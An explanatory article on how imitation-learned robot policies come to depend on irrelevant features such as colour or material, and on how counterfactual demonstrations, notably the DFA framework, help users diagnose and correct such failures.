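# How people diagnose and correct a robot policy's reliance on task-irrelevant features

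## What does it mean for a robot policy to rely on an irrelevant feature?

A robot policy is a function, usually a neural network, that maps what the robot observes to the action it takes. Many robots now learn their policies from recorded examples. A policy can succeed all through training while relying on a feature of the scene that has nothing to do with the task, such as an object's colour or material. When that feature changes, the policy fails. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that learned to fetch mugs in a factory where all the mugs were ceramic or metal. When its new owner asks it to fetch a glass mug at home, the robot crashes.

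The owner sees only a robot running into a coffee table, and could blame the table, or the spot where the mug stood, at least as easily as the glass. Some robotics researchers study how people can find the feature responsible for such a failure and correct the policy's dependence on it.

Policies of this kind mostly come from *imitation learning*, also called behavioural cloning. People record *demonstrations*, which are sequences of observations and correct actions, and a training procedure adjusts the network until it reproduces the actions. In *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (2024), the quantity that training minimises has this form:

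$$\mathcal{L}_{BC} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\,\|\pi(s)-a\|_2^2\,\right]$$

Here $s$ is an observation, $a$ is the demonstrator's action, $\pi(s)$ is the policy's action and $D$ is the set of demonstrations. The loss is the squared distance between the two actions, averaged over $D$, and it is zero when the policy reproduces every recorded action exactly. It does not constrain what the policy does in situations outside $D$.

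A *distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a policy is trained in and those it is used in. Peng and colleagues describe such shifts in terms of *concepts*, which are nameable properties of an object such as colour or material, and *instantiations*, which are the values a concept takes, such as red or glass. The factory robot had encountered several instantiations of material, but never glass. A feature is *task-relevant* if the user wants the robot's behaviour to depend on it, and *task-irrelevant* otherwise. Policies come to depend on irrelevant features through *spurious correlations*, which are links between a feature and the correct action that hold in the training data but not in general.

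### Why more of the same data does not help

Suppose a robot stands at position 0 on a line. Every training scene contains one object, a red square at some position $x$, and the demonstrator always moves straight to it, so the recorded action is $a = x$. Write $r$ for the position of whatever is red and $q$ for the position of whatever is square. Two candidate rules are

$$\pi_{\text{red}}(s) = r, \qquad \pi_{\text{square}}(s) = q.$$

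In every training scene $r = q = x$, so both rules have an error of $(x-x)^2 = 0$ on each demonstration, and $\mathcal{L}_{BC} = 0$. The same holds for any blend $wr + (1-w)q$, so infinitely many rules fit the data perfectly. Adding demonstrations doesn't change this as long as each one shows a red square.

In a new scene with a red circle at −3 and a blue square at +3, the first rule sends the robot to −3, the second sends it to +3, and an even blend leaves it at 0. If the user wants squares, the rule "go to red" has a squared error of $(-3-3)^2 = 36$ in this scene, although its error was zero throughout training. If the user wants red things instead, the second rule fails.

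*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal definition. Let $u$ stand for the task-relevant factors of an observation $x$, $v$ for all the others, and $y$ for the action. A policy has learned a shortcut if $\pi(y \mid x) \neq \pi(y \mid u)$, that is, if its actions depend on something besides $u$. This can happen whenever $u$ and $v$ are not independent in the training data, $p_{\text{train}}(u,v) \neq p_{\text{train}}(u)\,p_{\text{train}}(v)$.

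Xing and colleagues found the same structure in an experiment on a real arm. They further trained $\pi_0$, a large policy that follows written instructions, on two sets of demonstrations, each pairing a different camera viewpoint with a different instruction. When they swapped the pairs, the policy succeeded only 20% of the time and often carried out the instruction that had been paired with the viewpoint in training. They then added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints. Success on the swapped pairs rose to 75% and the shortcut disappeared, although the new data never showed those pairs. In simulation, they raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, and another policy's success on unfamiliar combinations dropped to zero.

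When the training data are consistent with more than one rule, something other than the data determines which rule a policy learns. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained two models of the SmolVLA family on identical demonstrations. The models share an architecture but contain different pretrained vision-language models. The robot had to put a cup on the left or the right target as instructed. In training, the purple cup always went left, with a blue towel in the background, and the green cup always went right, without the towel. Both models succeeded in every trial that kept these pairings. When the cues contradicted the instruction, one model still succeeded in 47.5% of trials, while the other followed the cues every time and never succeeded. Gerigk and colleagues trained each model only once per condition, so the exact percentages deserve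 little weight, but the gap is much too wide to be noise in the trials.

### Causal confusion and goal misgeneralization

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), an older but still influential paper, examines policies that mistake a correlate of the demonstrator's action for its cause. In its hypothetical example, a network learns to drive from images that show the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network learns to brake when the light is on, and it fails on the road. An identical network that cannot see the dashboard drives well.

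The car is a thought experiment, but the researchers also ran a real test with the video game Pong. They trained one policy on the ordinary screen and another on a screen that also showed the player's previous action. The second policy predicted the expert's moves better on demonstrations it had not seen, but it played worse. Checking a policy on held-out demonstrations is the usual safeguard, and here it favoured the worse policy because held-out demonstrations come from the same expert and carry the same correlations.

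*Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang and colleagues, 2025) measured how well a policy's previous action predicts its next one. Older policies, which output a single best guess, relied on their past actions more than the human demonstrators had. Modern diffusion policies, which build an action sequence by removing noise step by step, relied on them too little, 10 to 100 times less than the demonstrators did. So policies that merely copy their last action are no longer typical.

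Policies can still learn spurious correlations from the robot's history. *BPP* (Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied a simulated task in which the robot enters a password on a keypad and must keep track of how many buttons it has pressed. When the network was trained to extract that number, it became more accurate on expert recordings, but its success rate when controlling the robot fell from about 56% to 19%. Mark and colleagues attribute the drop to demonstrations that contain too few of the histories a robot produces once it starts making its own mistakes. Recent work also supports the older finding that giving a policy less information can help. In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025), policies that received only camera images, without readings of the robot's own posture, succeeded 85% of the time at unfamiliar heights, compared with 0% for policies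 that received both.

The second account comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a reward signal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent in a new environment keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal. In one experiment, similar to the red-square example, they rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then tested it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 runs. The reward was correct, so this failure differs from one caused by a badly specified reward.

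Follow-up work does not support the conclusion that neural networks generally prefer colour to shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to reach a yellow line in a simplified version of the maze. When they replaced the red line in the test with a green one, many agents chose the line over the yellow gem and others still chose the gem, although the agents differed only in the random seed of their training run. An image reaches the network as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is red plus green. They argue that agents which had learned to detect the yellow line through the green channel took the green line for the goal. The apparent preference for shape was largely a result of how the images encode colour. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential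 Reinforcement Learning*, then trained one maze agent for each of 12 combinations of shape and colour, and found that shape tended to guide these agents more strongly than colour. Diagnosing a particular robot therefore requires testing its own policy rather than applying a general rule about networks, and the feature the policy uses may not match any concept that a person would think to name.

In the red-square case, adding one separating demonstration to 999 ordinary ones raises the average loss of "go to red" from 0 to only 0.036, so a training run that stops a little short of the optimum may leave the rule in place. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result for reinforcement learning in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They showed that some policy that counts as near-optimal in training will pursue a substitute goal in use if the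 share of training situations that separate the two goals is no larger than the tolerance within which training finds the optimum. The theorem does not establish how often training finds such a policy. But Langosco and colleagues found that a small share of separating examples helped in a game where the agent had to reach a coin. When the coin was always at the right-hand end, the agent learned to run right and ignored a coin placed elsewhere. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the error.

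In goal misgeneralization, strictly defined, a robot keeps its skills, so the mug crash doesn't qualify. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), which used a video model to predict how a robot policy would behave, describes a closer case. In many of the predicted failures with an unfamiliar object, the policy steered to a more familiar object instead. *Fast Adaptation via Human Diagnosis of Task Distribution Shift*, the workshop paper that preceded the mug example, distinguishes policies that fail because they have not identified the goal from those that fail because they lack the skill to reach it. The two faults may call for different retraining.

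### What changed, and whether it should have mattered

In the cases so far, an experimenter fixed the right answer in advance, which doesn't happen in a home. Peng and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of shift. In a *state shift*, the scene differs from training, as when a glass mug replaces a ceramic one. In a *reward shift*, the user wants something other than what the policy was trained for. A *reward function* scores states or behaviour by how well they serve what the user wants. In their example, a user who would be happy with any fruit asks the robot to "get the fruit", but training may have taught it to get apples. If the robot leaves the oranges in the bowl, it is doing what it was trained to do, but the user still counts that as a failure.

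Both shifts can occur at once, and neither the policy nor the user can identify beforehand which has occurred. In the glass mug example, material is irrelevant to an owner who wants all mugs handled alike, so the robot should ignore it. Another owner may consider the glass object a cup and want a robot that fetches mugs to leave it alone. The scene and the policy are the same in both homes, but material is task-relevant only in the second. The maze is ambiguous in the same way. Langosco and colleagues note that chasing the yellow gem is an error only if the designer meant the agent to collect lines.

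A diagnosis thus has to answer two questions. Which feature changed the policy's behaviour? And should it have?

Which feature a policy relies on is a fact about the policy, regardless of what anyone wants. In principle, a tester can identify the feature by changing one feature, keeping the rest the same and running the policy again. In practice, it is easy to get this wrong. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports a case in which a robot had to pull a book off a shelf, horizontally if nothing lay on top of it and vertically if another book did.

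*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that had to pull a book off a shelf, horizontally if nothing lay on top of it and vertically if another book did. In training, a white background had accompanied the horizontal motion. With that background in place, the robot often pulled horizontally even when another book was on top, which made that book fall, and it succeeded only 44% of the time. One automatic method compared failed with successful states and identified the stacked book as the cause. Another traced the failures to the demonstrations that paired the white background with the horizontal pull, and rebalancing the data on that basis raised the success rate to 84%.

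Whether a feature should matter depends on what the user wants, which experiments on the robot cannot reveal. Misjudging this makes the policy worse, since a policy taught to ignore colour cannot serve a user who asked for the blue cup. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, trace many robot failures to this gap between what matters to the person and what the robot's network encodes. Peng and colleagues ask the user directly, but only after showing the same policy succeeding in an edited scene. The user can then judge one particular feature instead of guessing which of many caused the failure.

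## How can a robot show a person which feature made it fail?

The policy cannot produce that successful run in the scene where it has just failed, so Peng and colleagues change the scene and leave the policy as it is. Their framework, DFA, has three phases: diagnosis, feedback and adaptation.

1. The robot runs its policy in the new scene. The user watches and judges whether the run succeeded.
2. If the run failed, the user demonstrates the task once in the same scene.
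3. A program called a *state editor* makes altered copies of the starting scene. Each copy differs from the original in one or more concepts, such as the material of the mug.
4. The policy, with no retraining, runs from each altered scene, and the program compares its actions with the user's.
5. Among the scenes where the actions match, the program selects the one with the fewest changes. The user sees that run, called a *counterfactual demonstration*, alongside the failed one.

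The owner of the glass mug would see the robot crash, then see the same robot fetch a ceramic mug from the same spot. The coffee table is in both scenes, so the owner can stop suspecting it. The owner then says whether the material should matter. If it shouldn't, the program creates new training data in which the material varies.

### The smallest edit that works

An encoder $\Phi$ turns an image into a list of concepts. The entry $\Phi(s)_i^j$ records the value of concept $j$ for object $i$, for instance the colour of the mug, and a missing object gets zeros. The editor $f$ applies a change $\Delta\phi$ to the list, and a generative model $\Phi^{-1}$ turns the result back into an image, relying on the original image for everything the list leaves out. If $s_0'$ is the starting scene of the failed run, the edited scene is

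$$s_0^{cf} = \Phi^{-1}\big(f(\Phi(s_0'),\Delta\phi),\,s_0'\big).$$

The search then solves

$$\min_{\Delta\phi}\ \sum_{i,j}\mathbb{1}\big[\Phi(s_0')_i^j \neq \Phi(s_0^{cf})_i^j\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad |a_t^{cf}-a_t^h|<\epsilon\ \text{ for every step } t.$$

The sum counts the concepts that differ between the two scenes. The constraint requires that, at every step $t$, the policy's action in the edited scene, $a_t^{cf}$, be within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the action the user demonstrated, $a_t^h$. So the search looks for the fewest changes to the scene that would have made the policy act as the user did. The method edits only the starting scene, and what happens next depends on the policy's actions, so it needs a simulator or some other way to play the edited scene out.

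In 2D Navigation, the simplest of the three test environments, an agent has 20 steps to reach a red, green, blue or yellow goal in a 36-by-36-pixel image. In all ten training demonstrations, the agent starts at the top left, and the goal is at the bottom right and stays the same colour. Suppose that colour is red. When the goal is yellow in the test, the agent misses it.

In this invented example, the user moves the agent 1.5 pixels right and 1.5 pixels down at every step, and $\epsilon$ is 0.3. To keep the arithmetic short, the policy repeats one action for the whole run. Peng and colleagues measure the distance between two actions by adding up the absolute differences.

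| Goal colour | Policy's action (right, down) | Distance from the user's action |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow (the failed run) | (0.2, 1.4) | 1.4 |
| Green | (0.6, 0.9) | 1.5 |
| Blue | (0.0, 0.3) | 2.7 |
| Red | (1.4, 1.5) | 0.1 |

Only the red goal brings the policy within the tolerance, and it changes just one concept. The user sees the agent drift down the left-hand side, not towards any goal, and then go straight to a red goal in the same corner. The user marks colour as irrelevant if the task was "go to any goal", but if it was "go to the yellow goal", colour is relevant and the red run is not a useful example of correct behaviour.

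The program only feeds scenes to the policy and reads the resulting actions, so it needs neither the network's weights nor a record of which colours appeared in training. An owner could therefore diagnose a robot even if its manufacturer disclosed neither.

With access to the policy's network, a method can explain a failure using the policy's internal features. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) computes a failure score from these features and splits it into one contribution per named concept, based on how far that concept's features have drifted from their average in successful runs. For one failed attempt to grasp a bowl, the largest contributions showed that the policy had committed to closing the gripper before its features represented the bowl as within reach. The method can locate an error in the middle of a run, whereas DFA only compares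 whole runs. But it does not produce a scene in which the robot would have succeeded, and users have to trust that the features are named correctly.

### Image classifiers and Atari games

Peng and colleagues adapted their formula from a 2019 technique for explaining image classifiers. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph as one species of bird, and someone wants to know why it did not choose another. A program takes a second photograph, which the classifier assigns to the other species, and copies regions from it into the first until the label flips. The explanation is the smallest set of regions that flips the label. In practice, the program works on the network's internal map of the image and picks regions greedily, one at a time. *Making Heads or Tails* (2022) points out that this search can replace a wing with a head, and adds a term that favours swaps between matching body parts.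 DFA avoids the problem by editing named concepts.

Olson, Neal and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, carried the question over to agents that choose actions. For an agent that takes action $a$ in a game image $s$, they define a *counterfactual state* as a minimally changed image in which the agent takes a different action $a'$. Swapping regions works badly here because the result often breaks the rules of the game. They trained a generator to draw whole frames instead, and searched a compressed copy of the agent's own internal representation for the point

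$$z^* = \arg\min_z\ \|z-z_s\|_2^2+\log\big(1-\pi(D(z),a')\big),$$

where $z_s$ is the point for the original frame, $D$ converts a compressed point back into the agent's representation, and $\pi(D(z),a')$ is the probability that the agent takes $a'$. The first term keeps the new point near the old one. The second falls as $a'$ becomes more likely.

For the submarine game Seaquest, the method added an enemy to the left of the submarine to show what would make the agent turn round and fire. Other generated frames were less convincing: one Seaquest frame contained two submarines, and small objects such as the shot in Space Invaders tended to vanish. Thirty people without machine-learning expertise rated the generated Space Invaders frames 4.00 out of 6 for realism, against 4.97 for real ones. After seeing ten counterfactuals, 15 rated their understanding of the agent higher than before, 8 lower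 and 7 the same, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

DFA differs from this method in two ways that suit a robot's owner better. An Atari counterfactual explains a single action in a single frame, and in the study a heuristic chose which alternative action to explain. DFA's target is a whole run, and the person who wants the task done provides it.

### Counting the edits

With a goal and one distractor, 2D Navigation allows 24 edits, since each object can take any of four colours or be absent. A computer can try them all. VIMA, a simulated tabletop on which a robot arm picks up one object and places it on another, is much larger. It has up to four objects (the one to move, the one to put it on, and two distractors), 29 shapes and 81 colours. One object can therefore look 29 × 81 = 2,349 different ways, or 2,350 counting absence, and four objects give

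$$2350^4 \approx 3.05\times10^{13}$$

possible scenes. At one second per run, trying them all would take nearly a million years.

The search rarely has to try them all, because it can begin with the smallest edits. Changing a single shape or colour gives 4 × (28 + 80) = 432 scenes, which take about seven minutes to try at the same speed. Changing two gives roughly 79,000, which take 22 hours. The search takes too long to be practical when the failure has a joint cause that takes three or four changes to undo, or when no edit works, since the program can only establish that by trying everything.

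Peng and colleagues did not solve this problem. They acknowledge that their search used privileged access to an ordering of the objects and then tried the possible values by brute force, and that this may not be practical. A robot in a home would have no such ordering. If the responsible object is known, the program has at most 2,349 edits left to try.

They also used a shortcut that needs no privileged information. It removes an object, checks whether the policy's behaviour changes, and searches through the object's colours and shapes only if it does. This works well for distractors but reveals little about the object the robot has to pick up, since removing that object changes the behaviour whatever the cause of the failure. For future work, they suggested learning from similar tasks which edits to try first, and replacing the search with gradient descent. Ordinary gradient descent would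 require the policy's derivatives, so the method could no longer treat the policy as a black box. Research on classifiers has meanwhile focused on ordering the edits better. *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Weighted Segmentation* (2025) ranks the regions of an image by their meaning, discards the unimportant ones and edits the rest in order of importance.

### Where the assumptions give way

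DFA explicitly assumes that the designers know in advance a family of concepts that covers at least some of the causes of failure, though they need not know which values of those concepts will turn up. It also assumes that they have an editor that can change those concepts in a scene.

Sometimes the cause of a failure is not on the list of concepts the program can vary. Peng and colleagues tested this by moving the goal in 2D Navigation to the bottom left, with colour as the only available concept. No change of colour made the agent go there, so the program had no counterfactual to show, and the right answer for the user was "none of these". That answer is useful but leaves only the user's single demonstration to retrain on. Such cases may be common. Xing and colleagues traced failures to the camera's viewpoint, which a list of object shapes and colours would miss.

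A misleading counterfactual does more harm than a missing one. Suppose the robot fails because a lamp causes glare on a glass mug, and lighting is not on the list of features the explanation can vary. Changing the mug to ceramic removes the glare, and the robot succeeds. That counterfactual is true, but moving the lamp would also have worked, and the user never learns about the lamp. A counterfactual identifies a change that would have been enough for the robot to succeed, but it does not establish what differed from training.

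**The image editor may not make exactly the requested change.** A simulator can change a feature through a setting, but in a real kitchen the editor has to alter photographs, and the evidence on how well it does so is mixed. *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) used generative image editing to change one factor at a time in real robot observations, and reports realistic new objects with consistent lighting and shadows within each camera view. But when *LAMP* (2026) analyzed the failures of a manipulation system built on image editing, most came from the editor, which altered parts of the scene it should have left alone or failed to make the requested change. Either fault would corrupt a diagnosis. If the editor changes the background along with the mug, the user will blame the mug even if the background caused the failure. If the editor doesn't make the requested change, the program will wrongly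 rule out the true cause.

Still images also show only the beginning of a run. *Guardian* (2025) rejected image editors as a way to create examples of failed robot runs because current models "remain physically unreliable". Editing an object's appearance may also leave its physics unchanged, so a glass mug repainted as ceramic keeps the weight and slipperiness of glass unless someone edits those too. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) notes more generally that methods that do not model causal links can produce scenarios that could never occur.

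More than one edit can fix the same failure. A policy trained on red squares might fail on a yellow circle but succeed if the circle turns red or becomes a square. Each repair takes one change, so the formula gives no basis for preferring either. Peng and colleagues anticipated this and had the user check the proposed concept, but a user who sees only the red circle has no reason to ask about shape. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) lists two properties that good counterfactuals for classifiers should have: each should change a single concept, and together they should reveal all the features the model uses. DFA addresses only the first.

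Choosing the explanation that changes the fewest concepts also builds in a preference that a user may not share. In VIMA, an object has a shape and a colour, so deleting a distractor changes two concepts, while repainting it changes one. If either change would make the robot succeed, the program reports the distractor's colour as the cause, even though most people would blame the distractor's presence.

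One approach is to let the person choose what to change. In *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025), people edited a photograph using six drop-down menus and watched the classifier's prediction change. A robot's owner could test changes in the same way if each one did not require a complete run of the robot.

**The constraint can reject a successful policy.** It compares the policy's actions with the user's, but a policy can do the task properly with different actions. In the 2D example, suppose the policy goes 3 pixels right for ten steps and then 3 pixels down for ten. It reaches the same corner as the user, but every one of its actions is 3 pixels away from the user's, ten times the tolerance. The program would reject this successful run, and so reject the correct diagnosis. No safe value of $\epsilon$ solves the problem. A tolerance of 0.3 already lets the agent end up almost 6 pixels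 from the user's stopping point after 20 steps, and a looser one would start to accept failed runs.

How much this matters depends on the task. In VIMA, an action is a single pick-and-place instruction, which leaves little room for variation. In an open grid, a goal four squares across and four down can be reached by 70 equally short routes. Peng and colleagues mention that distances between whole trajectories could replace the step-by-step comparison, and *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a distance designed for sequences of actions. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) loosens the constraint in another way, although for ordinary imitation learning. It treats a demonstration as evidence of what the person meant and considers actions the person could have intended but did not perform. Checking for success directly would be simpler,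 but that requires the user's reward function, which DFA does not have. The experiments by Peng and colleagues could not expose the problem because the demonstrations came from an ideal demonstrator instead of the participants.

Peng and colleagues also make an assumption they do not list, which is that the policy always returns the same action for the same image, so one run per edit is enough. Many current policies draw their actions at random from a learned distribution. If such a policy succeeds in 40% of its attempts at a scene, and the program tries five edits that have no effect, the chance that at least one of them appears to fix the failure is $1-0.6^5$, or 92%. Repeating every run many times would solve this, but it would multiply the length of a search that is already too long.

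### Counterfactual scenes for a real robot

Few researchers have taken generated scenes out of the simulator. Remman and Lekkas (2025), in *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning-Controlled Mobile Robots using 2D LiDAR*, did so for a small wheeled robot that steers by a laser scanner, which measures the distance to the nearest obstacle in 180 directions. The user specifies a range of speeds and turning rates, and the program looks for obstacles that would put the policy's output in that range. A general-purpose tool that altered the 180 readings separately produced noise. Remman and Lekkas's program instead places circles and rectangles and computes what the scanner would measure. It searches for good layouts with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and mutates the best candidates. Like DFA, the method treats the policy as a black box.

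Researchers used a program to find what would make a robot in an empty room reverse. All four layouts they display have an obstacle directly in front of the robot. When they put a cardboard box there, the real robot began by reversing. In another test, they asked why a robot facing a box tended to turn left. The program generated 100 layouts that would make it turn right, and in every one the only obstacles were on the left. A set like this is much more persuasive than a single counterfactual because it leaves little room for a rival explanation.

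Remman and Lekkas had less success when they tried to trick the robot into a crash. With a large box in front of the robot, they asked the program what would make the robot drive forward, and it proposed adding more obstacles ahead. When they added a small box, the robot moved forward at first, then manoeuvred around both boxes. They conclude that an agent's action at one step may not predict what it does next. DFA guards against this by matching every action in the run, but it needs a full run for each edit. DFA users also don't have to express the behaviour they want as a range of velocities. Remman and Lekkas did not test whether their scenes help people who know nothing about the robot.

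Other recent work omits either the user or the scene. *It's Not Just More Demos* (2026) uses paired scenes to find the visual changes that disturb a policy, without involving a user. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) involves a user but no scene. Its robot learns a reward function from demonstrations and infers which features the demonstrator neglected by measuring how much each feature varies between demonstrations. Someone who always holds a cup upright but passes a laptop at widely varying distances has given clear evidence about the cup's orientation and almost none about the distance to the laptop. The program compares these variations with simulated runs in which a feature did or did not matter, picks the most probable set of neglected features, and tells the user, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop. The user then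 gives new demonstrations with that feature in mind.

This study addresses the opposite error from the one in the mug example, since the robot has missed something relevant, but one of its comparisons bears directly on DFA. Twelve people each taught a real robot arm under three conditions: the robot simply asked for demonstrations, first performed the task as it then understood it, or named the feature it was unsure about. Naming the feature improved the learned reward by 0.021, measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst test runs. The reward got slightly worse after a simple request (−0.018) and after a performance (−0.016), so watching the robot's mistaken behaviour first did not significantly improve people's teaching. The gain from naming the feature is small and can't be credited to the explanation alone, because the learning method gave extra weight to the named feature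 only in that condition. The robot also always named the right feature, by design.

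## Do people identify the feature more accurately with this help?

Without help, people are poor at finding the feature. Before their main study, Peng and colleagues ran a pilot in VIMA, the simulated tabletop. Five people each saw five tasks and selected the concepts they thought were relevant, with no counterfactual to guide them. None did better than chance.

In the interviews afterwards, two participants said they had listed more concepts than the task needed. For "pick up the flower and put it on the pan", the correct concepts were the object's shape and the goal's shape. They added both colours because they could not tell how the concepts affected the robot and including everything seemed safer. The other three listed too few. For "pick up the object and put it on the blue pan", they chose the goal's colour but left out its shape, because it did not occur to them that the goal might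 not be a pan in another scene.

Either error would do damage if a program used it to generate new training data. If the program treats colour as relevant, it won't vary colour in the new data, and the robot will go on depending on it. If the program treats the goal's shape as irrelevant, it will teach the robot to put things on anything blue. The pilot is weaker evidence about how well people diagnose failures, though, because Peng and colleagues scored people on identifying which concepts the task depended on, whereas the owner of the glass mug has to find the one that broke the policy.

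Merker and colleagues saw people misjudge a real robot arm's problem in much the same way. Participants knew that only four features mattered, and the researchers reminded them of these before each condition. After watching the robot carry the mug in its flawed way, participants often focused on the wrong feature. When the robot named the feature, most focused on the one it named.

### The main study

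Twenty people aged 18 to 35 took part in person at MIT, and only 10% of them had worked with machine learning. Each person saw 12 tasks: three in 2D Navigation, six in VIMA and three in Minigrid, a grid world where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The robot failed because an object had changed, because a distractor had appeared, or because of something outside the list of concepts, such as an object's position.

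Participants watched the failed run, and in one condition they also saw the counterfactual demonstration. They then named the concepts they held responsible, which could be one, several or none, and said whether those concepts should matter for the goal the researchers had assigned. To be correct, an answer had to name both the right object and the right concept. For a distractor, it had to include every concept, so both shape and colour in VIMA. If the cause was not on the list, the correct answer was "none".

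Peng and colleagues collected 240 answers. People who saw the counterfactual identified the cause significantly more often in all three environments (p < .001 in each), and the gain was largest in VIMA. The paper shows the accuracies only in a bar chart without percentages, so it does not report the exact size of the gains.

The gain is larger in VIMA because the feature is harder to identify there without help. When 2D Navigation has no distractor on screen, the goal's colour is the only listed concept that could be at fault, so people choose between that and "none". In VIMA, as many as eight concepts could be at fault, and it is hard to tell from a failed run which one was unfamiliar to the robot.

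The counterfactual, by contrast, nearly gives people the answer, because they only have to spot the difference between two scenes. Even when people saw no counterfactual, this hinted that the answer was "none". A sentence such as "it fails because the goal is yellow" might work just as well, but Peng and colleagues did not test one.

Research on Atari agents also suggests that people use counterfactuals to spot differences. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), which extended the Atari work of Olson and colleagues, participants identified a flawed agent that was blind to one of the objects in the game significantly more often with counterfactual frames (p = .0011). When asked what had helped, participants most often (34%) answered "mostly highlights", the marks showing which parts of the frame had changed. One participant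 called them "the easiest way to see what was changing from the original state".

### How far to trust the result

Peng and colleagues describe their experiment as between-subject, meaning different people took part in each condition, and refer to a baseline group and an experimental group. But in their account of the procedure, each participant answers from the failed run alone, "next" sees the counterfactual, and then answers again. The number of answers fits the between-subject description better, since 20 people with 12 tasks each give 240 answers if they answer once per task and 480 if they answer twice.

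If the same people answered twice, practice may explain part of the gain, because they had longer to think about the failure and could revise a first guess they already doubted. A comparison with people who answered twice without seeing a counterfactual would have measured this effect. Practice could also have made the gap look smaller. People who have seen several counterfactuals know what kind of change tends to make the robot fail, so their first guesses on later runs may be better. If there were two separate groups of about ten, practice is not a concern, but one unusually good participant could noticeably raise a group's average.

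The statistical test also treats all the answers as independent, although each person gave several. Someone who is good at noticing distractors is likely to notice them every time. For two separate groups, a standard correction divides the test statistic by

$$1+(m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of answers per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between answers from the same person. In VIMA $m$ is 6. If $\rho$ is 0.2, which is a guess, the divisor is 2. A p-value of .001 corresponds to a statistic of 10.8 in this test, and halving that gives a p-value of about .02. The gain in VIMA would probably survive the correction, but with much less to spare than the published figure suggests.

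It is less clear whether the gain would carry over to a home. Participants chose from a short list of concepts after seeing an example of each kind of change. A robot's owner would have neither the list nor the examples, so unaided diagnosis would be even harder. Every search for a counterfactual also started from an ideal demonstration, and a clumsy one could spoil the counterfactual.

### Whether the feature should have mattered

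To test the second half of the diagnosis, Peng and colleagues gave some tasks a broad goal, such as "go to any goal", and others a narrow one, such as "go to the blue object". With narrow goals, participants correctly rejected the counterfactual (for instance, a run to a red object) 79% of the time.

Someone who rejected every counterfactual would score 100% on that measure, so the figure means little without the answers for the broad goals. Peng and colleagues found that the two sets of answers differed significantly (p < .001), which means people were judging the feature against the goal.

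They still got it wrong about one time in five, and the program would then have taught the robot to ignore a colour the user had asked for. The 79% figure is also a rough estimate because it rests on at most about 80 answers. Eight of each person's 12 tasks involved a changed object or a distractor, and half of those had narrow goals.

The researchers also wrote the goals, which often named the feature that mattered, as in "go to the blue object". Real owners know what they want better than participants who have just read a goal, which should help. But they may never have considered whether they care about the mug's material, and the three people in the pilot who listed too little had the same trouble imagining other cases.

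### Other explanations of the same kind of failure

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest comparison. It randomly assigned 70 people to two groups, which avoids the confusion over who answered what. Participants watched a simulated agent fail to make coffee from a made-up recipe with ingredients such as lava, so that common sense about coffee would not help. Both groups saw a video and four snapshots of the run. One group also saw, beside each snapshot, an image of what the agent had expected the world to look like.

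To make those images, the researchers trained a second model on the agent's experience in reverse order. Given the situation the right action would have led to, the model reconstructs the situation that should have come before it. Participants then chose an object and a verb phrase, each from a list of four, so a random guess would be right about 6% of the time.

| What had changed in the scene | Correct with the images | Correct without them |
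|---|---|---|
| An essential object had moved | 86% | 33% |
| An essential object was missing | 84% | 42% |
| An essential object was blocked | 62% | 27% |
| A non-essential object was missing | 27% | 3% |
| All four scenarios | 65% | 27% |

The difference was significant in every scenario, and the two groups took about the same time. The last scenario is the most like the mug, because the agent had come to depend on an object that the recipe did not require. Only one of the 33 people without the images worked that out, and only 10 of the 37 with them did. People look for causes among the things that matter to them, which by definition leaves out irrelevant features.

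These conditions were also favourable. Singh and colleagues deliberately trained each agent in a single unchanging layout so that it would fail when something moved. The agent's expectations were therefore simple enough for the images to show clearly. A robot trained in hundreds of kitchens would not have a single expected scene to display.

Written explanations can also help. *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (2021) showed simulated robot failures in an office to 45 people in three groups. One group had no explanation, one read hand-written explanations that gave the context of the failure and the robot's earlier steps, and one read model-generated explanations of the same kind. Explanations significantly improved people's ability to identify the failure and, by a smaller margin, the solution. The generated explanations worked as well as the hand-written ones.

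The evidence is less consistent for displays of what the network attends to. In *Fast Adaptation via Human Diagnosis of Task Distribution Shift*, participants saw a mask over the scene that showed what the policy was using. The mask helped them distinguish a robot with the wrong goal from one that lacked the skill, significantly better than watching the robot's actions did.

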